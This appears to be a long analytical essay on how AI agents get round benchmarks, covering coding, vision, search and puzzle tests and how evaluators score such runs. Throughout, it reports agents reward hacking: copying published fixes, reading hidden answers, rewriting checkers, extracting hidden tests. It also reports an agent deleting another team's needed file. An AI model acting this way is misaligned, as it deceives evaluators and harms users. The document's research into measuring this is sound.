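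| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The restrictions hardly affected Opus 4.6, so they also made progress since that model look slower. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the ordinary harness but by only 6 in the strict one. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, drops from above Opus 4.6 to below it.

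The 63% figure makes the problem look larger than the rerun does. If every pass with a retrieved fix counted as a failure, Opus 4.8 would score about 32% on SWE-bench Pro. But it scored 73.0% in the rerun, when it couldn't look the fixes up, so it could evidently have solved many of those tasks without them. An agent that looks up a fix hasn't demonstrated the skill in that run, but it may still have it. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, since agents tried more shortcuts when told to keep working without stopping.

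Training models on test results can make the problem much worse. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) compared two versions of a coding model, one trained with a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as searching for the original fix, and one trained without it. In the table, a clean pass is one that did not trigger the monitor.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
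|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank the version trained without the monitor higher on all three benchmarks, even though it has far fewer clean passes. The clean figures are imperfect, because the unmonitored model might have solved some of the flagged tasks without a shortcut, and the monitored model may have learned to avoid the patterns the monitor detects.

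### The current standing of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a specific function name that was not in the description.

OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. The models had seen this material in training. An agent can therefore copy a fix from memory even without internet access.

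In April 2026, one of the creators of SWE-bench Verified called the benchmark "saturated at 93.9%", a score by an Anthropic model, in a Hacker News discussion titled *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed about 30. It must then have passed at least 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit had judged extremely difficult or impossible because of faults in the tasks. The audit may have been too harsh, or the model may have guessed well, but memorization is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company thought almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the project's later release notes.

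Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but some developers still use it to test small models. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) reports a score of 72.4% for a seven-billion-parameter model, part of a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team blocked network access while the agent worked.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. In one task, the description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two. OpenAI did not name another replacement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly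 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Repairs are possible but take a lot of work. For the second version of SWE-bench Pro, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks, according to Rajan. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, an AI attacker could still pass 23 with patches that didn't match the real fixes.

### The K2-Horizon audit

Agents also find answers on benchmarks that are not built from old bug reports. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, such as recovering a damaged database. The K2 Team ran its largest model eight times on each task, and 500 of the 712 runs passed, a score of 70.2%.

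The team then had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the agent had solved each passed task by its own reasoning or by exploiting something in the environment. They gave the judge the full trajectory, the reference solution and the test results. It flagged 24 passes (4.8%), all on 10 of the 89 tasks. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

| What the agent did | Passes flagged |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in files used to set up the task | 8 |
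| Copied the fix from the public software project behind the task | 5 |
| Used correct results left among the task's files to build or check its answer | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution and tests | 4 |
| Made the tests pass without solving the task | 2 |

The agent found information it wasn't supposed to have in 22 of the 24 cases and tricked the tests in the other two. Hiding the answers better would therefore have prevented more of these passes than making the tests stricter.

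The overall rate also understates how badly some tasks were affected. The judge flagged 30% of the 80 attempts on the ten tasks. The benchmark's maintainers can therefore concentrate on repairing those ten tasks instead of all 89.

Some of the flagged runs involved real work. In the database task, the agent opened the database, which deleted the log it needed for the recovery. It then found the task's public files online, downloaded the missing log and carried out the recovery itself. This showed that it could do the recovery, but it passed only because it had found the benchmark's files.

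The five copied fixes all came from one task, and a working engineer might well have copied the fix too. If they counted as legitimate, the corrected score would be 67.6% instead of 66.9%. Errors by the judge could change the score by about as much. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the honest passes, about five of the 24 flags would be mistakes. The audit doesn't report the judge's error rate.

### OWE-Bench's rule for counting exploits

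*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft, have time limits of 4 to 18 hours. It counts an exploit attempt only if the agent took an action whose purpose is plain from its commands, such as altering the scoring software or trying to recover hidden answers. An agent's written reasoning can support the finding but isn't required, because models differ greatly in how much of it they show. Attempts that fail or that the agent later undoes still count, but reusing public code does not.

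AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs by 14 models, and people checked every finding included in the count. They found workaround attempts in 38 runs (1.3%). Ten of these were less clear-cut than the rest because the agents had reused worked examples that came with a design task. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%, and most of its attempts were on a single task.

The attempts had almost no effect on the results. Only eight earned any reward, and when Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, no model's average fell by more than 0.13 points and no rank changed. None of the attempts to tamper with the scoring software raised a score, because a separate machine graded the work with a clean copy of the tests.

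The 1.3% is not directly comparable with the K2 Team's 4.8%, which is a share of passes and includes copied public fixes. Cole and colleagues also left out 11 borderline cases and recorded false claims of success separately. Their rule makes each finding easy to defend, but it will miss an agent whose commands look legitimate.

The benchmark could allow public code because copying it isn't enough to do well. It includes only tasks that would still leave an engineer substantial work after adapting what was publicly available. On the tasks where the closest public tools were tested, none scored above 0.259 out of 1. Agents could search a copy of the web from 1 October 2026, before the tasks were public, so they couldn't find the solutions there.

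To check whether searching helped, the team ran five models with and without it. The average difference was 0.003 on the same scale, too small to distinguish from zero. WeaveBench used the same kind of ablation to measure dependence on the GUI, but here a difference near zero is the desired result. Suitable tasks are scarce, however. The team kept 26 of the approximately 400 that passed the automated checks.

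### Tests that contradict the specification

ImpossibleBench (2025) changes tests so that they contradict the task's specification. For example, the specification might require a list in ascending order while a test requires descending order. An agent that follows the specification will fail, so any pass shows that the agent did not follow it. This avoids the need to judge what counts as a shortcut.

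On an ordinary benchmark, the pass rate *P* is the sum of two parts:

*P* = *h* + *k*

where *h* is the share of tasks the agent passes honestly and *k* is the share it passes by a shortcut. The score gives only the total. On ImpossibleBench *h* is zero by design, so the pass rate equals *k*, with no need for a judge to read the trajectories.

That value of *k* can't simply be subtracted from the agent's score on another benchmark. An agent that can pass honestly has less reason to take a shortcut, which may be why some models exploited ImpossibleBench far more often than EvilGenie. A pass on ImpossibleBench doesn't prove dishonest intent. A programmer who finds that the tests contradict the specification might reasonably decide that the specification is out of date, although a careful one would mention the conflict.

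Rajan lists several other environments whose design reveals the shortcut, including EvilGenie, CATCH and Countdown-Code. Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench also belongs to this group, since it records whether an agent opens a planted folder of solutions. Agents can still solve its tasks honestly, so its rates of shortcut use are probably a better guide to what agents do on ordinary tasks.

A GUI benchmark could use the same idea by requiring a particular menu command that its designers had removed from the program. A correct final state would then show that the agent had used another route. OSWorld's impossible tasks test only whether an agent reports that it can't complete them, not whether it bypasses the interface.

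### Looking up a fix and scripting a spreadsheet

Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow access to the web and the project's history, because developers normally use an existing fix when they know of one. But an agent that copies the fix does not have to find the fault, so its pass is not evidence that it can debug, any more than completing a spreadsheet task with a script is evidence that it can use a GUI.

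An agent that completes a spreadsheet task with a script can usually do the same with the user's next spreadsheet, provided the machine allows scripts. Its success is weak evidence of GUI skill, but it still suggests that the agent will complete similar work in future. Looking up a published fix is weak evidence of future success, because a new fault in a company's private code has no published fix to copy. Every SWE-bench task has one only because the designers chose faults that developers had already fixed.

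For a company with private code, Opus 4.8's 73.0% score on SWE-bench Pro is a better guide than its 87.1% score. The higher score may be more relevant to a team that maintains old copies of open-source software, because a newer version often contains the fix. The special-cased calendar program would be useless to both the company and the team.

Blocking lookups is also easier to justify than banning scripts. Hiding a fix that did not exist when someone reported the fault puts the agent in the original developer's position, but banning scripts removes a tool that many users would let their agent have. But Cursor's strict harness goes further than it needs to by removing the project's whole history. Developers often search older changes to find out when a fault first appeared, and agents can still do this in SWE-bench because its maintainers removed only the later changes.

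## Workarounds in vision, search and puzzle benchmarks

A coding agent can copy a published fix that it can access, and benchmarks for vision and web search have a similar weakness. A model can often answer a question about a picture from the wording alone, and a search agent can find the benchmark's answers instead of the fact it was looking for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is less clear-cut because people disagree about whether the help some models receive is part of the skill being tested.

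### Answering without the image

Visual question answering is meant to test whether a model can use a picture to answer questions about it, but a model can answer that a banana is yellow without using the picture.

According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), many questions in the first image question-answering datasets could be answered from language patterns alone. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues rebalanced one dataset with pairs of images for which the same question had different answers. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues built test sets in which the most common answers differed from those in the training data. The problem returned with newer benchmarks. MMStar (2024) consists of questions that people selected because they seemed to need the image, and MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, excludes questions that text-only models could solve.

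The usual control is a blind baseline, where the tester removes the images but keeps the questions. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) extends this to four conditions: image and question, image only, question only, and neither. The model always sees the answer options, so the last condition shows how often it can work out the answer from the options alone.

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

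These percentages include lucky guesses. On a benchmark of yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with the images could toss a coin without them and still keep 71% of its accuracy. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with the formula

retained share = (*B* − *c*) / (*A* − *c*)

where *A* is the accuracy with the image, *B* the accuracy without it and *c* the accuracy of random guessing. The table applies the formula to Asadi and colleagues' results on MMMU-Pro, where each question has four options and *c* is 25%.

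| Model | With image | Without image | Share retained | Share retained, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |

The correction makes a considerable difference, but all three models still keep at least a third of their advantage over guessing. The best model also depends most on the images.

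How much accuracy a model keeps without images also depends on the benchmark. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 79% of its above-chance accuracy on HallusionBench when images were removed, but only 23% on MathVista.

A model can answer questions about an image without seeing it by using general knowledge or patterns in how people write questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The text model they started from came out a year before the benchmark, so it probably learned patterns in the questions rather than memorising the answers.

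The wording of the blind prompt also affects the result. When told that the image was missing and asked to guess, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and better in five, than when it wasn't told. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns without the warning that it doesn't use otherwise, though they haven't identified the mechanism. A prompt that mentions the missing image, like the one in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, may therefore underestimate how much a model can do without it.

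Reading the model's reasoning cannot replace the baseline. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images without supplying them, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and these descriptions looked much like their descriptions of images they had been given.

### What filtering does to a benchmark

Benchmark designers can also use blind runs, in which models answer without the image, to remove questions. Asadi and colleagues dropped every MMMU-Pro question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly in a blind run, which left 428 of 1,730. GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the full benchmark, but on the remaining questions it scored 67.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2%.

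It would be a mistake to conclude that three quarters of MMMU-Pro doesn't need the images. If three models guess independently on questions with four options, at least one of them will be right on

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

of the questions. The filter could therefore remove more than half of a benchmark on which every question needed the image. Real models tend to make the same guesses, so luck probably removed fewer than that here, but it still accounts for much of the loss.

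Filtering also skews the set of questions that remain. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter had removed the questions that the model guessed correctly from the text, so a model that still relied on such guesses could do worse than chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering. Designers could lose fewer good questions by repeating the blind runs with the options in a different order and removing only the questions that a model answers correctly every time.

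Passing a vision test without the image shows that a model didn't need it, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Scriptable OSWorld tasks have the same ambiguity, because an agent that could use a script may still click through the GUI. The practical consequences differ, though. A script still fills in the user's spreadsheet, while an answer based only on the question's wording would be the same whatever the patient's X-ray showed.

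### Finding the answers instead of the facts

Banning retrieval from a search benchmark would remove the skill the benchmark is meant to test. A legitimate success and a workaround can involve the same queries and clicks and differ only in the page where the agent found the answer.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave that name to cases where a search turns up a source containing the test question, or a near-copy, together with its answer. They studied three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. For about 3% of questions, agents found the benchmark's own data on Hugging Face. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site. A leak affecting only 3% of questions can raise a total score by at most about 3 percentage points.

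Leaks can be much more common on older tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. An AI judge decided whether a page revealed the answer. In a check against human labels on one benchmark, the judge found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. The table gives the share of questions for which the agent found a leaked answer, and its accuracy immediately before and after finding it.

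| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 8% | 18% | 82% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% | 8% | 90% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% | 0% | 80% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical) | 149 | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% | 8% | 48% |

The accuracy figures from before the leak are low partly because Wang and colleagues counted an agent as wrong if it had not yet answered. The later figures are lower than they would otherwise be because websites sometimes list the options in a different order, which could briefly mislead the agent.

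The paper's headline estimate, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, is less convincing. It appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions for which no search had returned a suspicious site. But the agent found an answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can't have added more than 2 points. On MedMCQA, the same comparison would suggest that contamination lowers scores, since the agent did better on the questions with no suspicious sites (90.2%) than overall (87.3%). The two groups of questions probably differ in difficulty, because an agent stuck on a hard question searches more and so has more chances to come across such a site.

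A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so most of its correct answers evidently did not depend on those pages.

### Which sources count

Wang and colleagues also tested an agent from Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as medical journals. It had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from journal articles. Probably not all of these leaks should count as contamination, because someone with a medical question would want an agent to find the study that answers it.

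As with published software fixes, a useful test is whether a similar source would exist for a new question. A doctor with an unusual case may well find a relevant article, but won't find an exam website with the case and its answer. By this test, reading the article counts as a success and reading the exam key counts as a workaround, even if the same search finds both.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that a model taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, had recognised the benchmark. An agent that recognises a benchmark can search for its answer key, which it would have no reason to do if it thought the question came from a user. Recognition alone isn't a workaround, since people sitting an exam also know they are being tested.

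The workarounds had little effect on the scores. Anthropic's corrected system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 11 "unintended solutions" in a multi-agent run. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system still answered eight correctly. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. Anthropic also found 11 such solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered only five correctly in the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic's original detection system had missed all of these cases, and others may remain.

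The best fix depends on where the agent searches. Dong, Ma and colleagues recommend a list of permitted sites when the benchmark runs on its own closed websites, and tasks and answers marked with dates when it uses the live web. Wang and colleagues would give all agents the same closed collection of documents, which makes comparisons fairer but removes the messiness of the real web.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) also prevents agents from answering from memory. According to The Decoder, its questions rely on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without web access, every model scored below 2%. People took about as long as on BrowseComp and solved a similar number of questions, so the new questions don't seem to be harder. Such a benchmark needs a constant supply of new questions, however, because its facts soon stop being recent.

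Date filters are an easier way to hide later information, but they work badly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them on questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Google's filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. A model's forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.10 with the leaked pages and 0.24 without them. Always answering 50% on yes/no questions would score 0.25, so the model had almost no forecasting skill without the leaks.

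### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to discover what its moves do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games are meant to test learning in an unfamiliar environment. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so an agent can't do well by trying everything.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the benchmark, keeps its main test games off the public web. ARC Prize aims to test people and models in the same way, so that neither has extra information or strategies. By default, models have no web search or tools for running code. ARC Prize reports results separately for two harnesses:

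- The *Standard* harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep.
- The *Provider Adapter* harness adds memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can keep working from it.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. It scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the previous model:

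| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. If "none" means the model produced no hidden reasoning, there was no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the game's history.

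OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI points out that it uses these features in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

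According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings ensures a fair comparison. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the challenge.

Neither side defends harnesses built for particular games. In a test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to a blog post by the company Noqta, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, would ban such harnesses but allow general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost.

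The adapter is legitimate under that rule, and it also seems a fair way to test learning. It contains no information about the games, and human players remember their own earlier reasoning without writing it down. In Lovett's terms, keeping track of past thoughts is closer to an access skill than to the target skill. The Standard score more narrowly measures how well a model learns when it can rely only on its notes, which still matters to anyone comparing models without the memory features their developers supply.

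The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in its title. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two features in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3%, so they can't produce a near-perfect score on their own. (OpenAI used the public games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.)

A tool for running code would be harder to justify. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness with such a tool, and the model wrote its own maze solver and other programs for individual games. The human players had nothing similar, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

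### What each control changes

The controls for vision, search and puzzles change different parts of the test, so their results need different readings.

| Benchmark | What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a pass then shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions | Removes the image | Question and options | The model didn't need the image |
| Web search | Blocks the pages with leaked answers | Question and the rest of the web | The agent can answer without the leak |
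| ARC-AGI-3 | Changes the harness | Model and games | The model can learn the game with that kind of memory |

Without the image, a model can't use the skill being tested, just as an agent can't on a desktop benchmark without the GUI, so any remaining passes are workarounds or lucky guesses. Blocking leaked answers, as Cursor's strict harness did for coding, removes the workaround instead, so the remaining passes are better evidence of the skill. Blocking therefore measures the skill more directly, but it works only if the tester can find every copy of the answers. It is hardly an option for image questions, because nobody can remove every hint from a question's wording.

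On ARC-AGI-3, a tester can hold the model fixed to measure the effect of the harness, or hold the harness fixed to compare models. Changing both makes the result hard to interpret. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness. That is 21 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the adapter, but almost 9 points above Astra's score on the Standard harness.

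## Deciding which workarounds count and correcting the score

An evaluator who finds a workaround in a run still has to decide what the run counts for. A scripted spreadsheet, a copied bug fix and a forged screenshot can all produce a recorded pass, but they don't deserve the same treatment. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the agent really achieve the outcome?
2. Did the task and its rules permit the route?
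3. Would the route work in real use, and would the user accept it?
4. Which claim should the score support?

This order saves work. If the agent didn't achieve the outcome, the pass is wrong for every purpose, and the evaluator can stop there. The intended claim matters mainly for passes that the other questions haven't ruled out.

A single sentence missing from a prompt can make it unclear whether a workaround is permitted. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found an example on CVE-Bench, where agents attack a server through a known vulnerability. GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the checker recorded a pass. The prompt hadn't said that the agent must use the vulnerability to cause the effect, so the attack was arguably permitted, even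 though it didn't show whether GPT-4o had the intended skill. CAISI has since added that rule, which clearly forbids the attack.

A route can also satisfy the literal instruction but be unacceptable to the user. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several software teams reuse. The agent did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed.

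### Four attempts at a slide deck

In one OSWorld task, which Epoch AI uses as an example, a presentation is open in LibreOffice Impress and the user asks the agent to duplicate the last two slides. A person would select the slides and choose the duplicate command from a menu. Suppose four agents try something else.

One agent writes a script that copies the two slides inside the file, then reloads the presentation. Another runs the same script even though its instruction ends with "use the application's menus". A third doesn't change the presentation but submits a doctored screenshot with two extra slides, which the grader accepts as evidence. A fourth also leaves the presentation unchanged, but rewrites the checker so that it always returns a pass.

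| Attempt | Slides duplicated? | Route permitted? | Counts as completing the task? | Counts as GUI skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menus, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Script, method left open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Script, menus required | Yes | No | No | No |
| Faked screenshot | No | No | No | No |
| Altered checker | No | No | No | No |

The permitted script should also work on the user's next deck if the machine allows scripts. But the evaluator has to check the whole deck before accepting the pass. If the script copied the text but lost the speaker notes, the agent didn't achieve the outcome, and the pass is wrong even as a measure of finished work.

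The hardest case to judge is the agent that ignored the instruction to use the menus and made the two slides with a script, because the user does have the slides. The user might have mentioned the menus out of habit and not care, or might care a lot because scripts had damaged earlier decks. The evaluator usually can't tell which, and the instruction is part of the request, so the run should fail. It should still get a different label from the faked screenshot, where the agent produced nothing and hid the failure.

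### Six responses and what they cost

The easiest response is to count workarounds as passes and rename the measure. Instead of "computer use", a leaderboard could report the share of desktop tasks that agents complete with a terminal and internet access. This is accurate, but anyone interested in GUI skill would have no score for it. New names also tend not to last. According to Epoch AI, even recent references to OSWorld-Verified mostly call it just "OSWorld".

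An evaluator who wants to measure the skill can instead treat a scripted pass as no evidence and leave the run out of the calculation, or count it as a failure. The two choices can give very different pass rates.

Suppose two hypothetical agents, C and D, attempt the same 100 tasks. C scripts 40 of them and passes 38, then does the other 60 through the GUI and passes 36. D does all 100 through the GUI and passes 50.

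| Treatment of C's scripted runs | Calculation for C | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the passes | (36 + 38) / 100 | 74% | 50% |
| Exclude the passes | 36 / (100 − 38) | 58% | 50% |
| Exclude all scripted runs | 36 / 60 | 60% | 50% |
| Fail the passes | 36 / 100 | 36% | 50% |

Agent C leads if the evaluator excludes its scripted passes and trails if the evaluator counts them as failures. The 58% is slightly too low as a measure of C's GUI skill because it excludes the 38 scripted passes but still counts the two scripted failures. Excluding all 40 scripted runs avoids this.

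A larger problem with the 60% is that C, like the earlier agent B, chose which tasks to script, so the 60 it left for the GUI may not be typical. Counting the scripted passes as failures keeps all 100 tasks but assumes that C couldn't have done any of those 38 with a mouse. This makes 36% the lowest GUI score consistent with the results, and not a good estimate of C's ability. Counting a pass as a failure is fair when the agent broke a stated rule, but it is a poor way to treat a permitted script, which the agent had no reason to avoid.

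The evaluator can replace the assumption with a measurement by closing the scripting route and having C repeat the 40 tasks. If C passes 18, its GUI score is (36 + 18) / 100, or 54%, and it leads D. If C passes fewer than 14, it trails D. Anthropic took this approach with BrowseComp, blocking the leaked answers and rerunning the affected questions. Reruns take time and computing power, and the evaluator has to be sure that the route is closed.

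The designer can also repair the task, for example by adding a check for the speaker notes, and issue a new version. This makes scores harder to compare across versions. Epoch AI calls OSWorld's continual changes highly atypical for a benchmark that isn't meant to be updated with new material. Under a good versioning policy, the designer would freeze and number each release, and rerun at least a few older models on the new one. Readers could then see how much of a rise in scores came from the repairs.

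Retiring a benchmark makes sense when faults affect so many tasks that a repaired version would be a different test. But it ends the historical record, and the replacement may be no better. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation five months later.

### METR's three estimates for one model

The choice between failing and excluding runs greatly affected the result when METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

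METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packaged code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and published estimates for three treatments:

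| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer points out that, with the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If the cheating runs counted as successes, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

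Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Counting the runs as failures gives a narrower interval only because it assumes that the model would have failed those tasks without cheating.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was the right approach, because when a result depends this much on how one group of runs is treated, the evaluator should publish all the versions and say that the test was inconclusive.

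A warning in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR results from 2025 in which the reward-hacking rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Warnings worked much better on most, but not all, of the newer models that Roth and colleagues tested.

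### Other scoring policies

If violations are rare, CAISI recommends that evaluators find the runs by hand and discard them. If violations affect many tasks, it recommends using an AI judge to check every run and automatically fail those that contain violations.

Whether a violation is counted as a failure or discarded hardly matters when violations are rare. If an agent passes 70 of 100 runs and one pass is a violation, counting that run as a failure gives 69%, and discarding it gives 69 out of 99, or 69.7%. But it is safer to use the same rule for all the models in a comparison. If violations were discarded for a model that cheats occasionally and counted as failures for one that cheats often, part of the gap between their scores would come from the change of method.

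Anthropic has also excluded runs with cheating or technical faults, such as broken tools, from the final score, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Software checks every transcript for these problems. People also reviewed every run that had received the maximum score, which is sensible because a successful exploit is likely to be among them. It would be more informative to report exclusions for cheating separately from those for technical faults, which are usually not the model's fault.

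Cole and colleagues gave successful exploits on OWE-Bench a score of zero, but also published the original scores of those runs. They mention another policy from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train a language model. There, a flagged run receives the score of the original model. A GUI benchmark with partial scores could likewise give a flagged run the score that the untouched machine would get. This would remove the benefit of the exploit without adding a penalty, so it suits a measure of capability better than a measure of honesty.

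### Checklists and automated audits

Benchmark designers can look for workarounds before anyone relies on the scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

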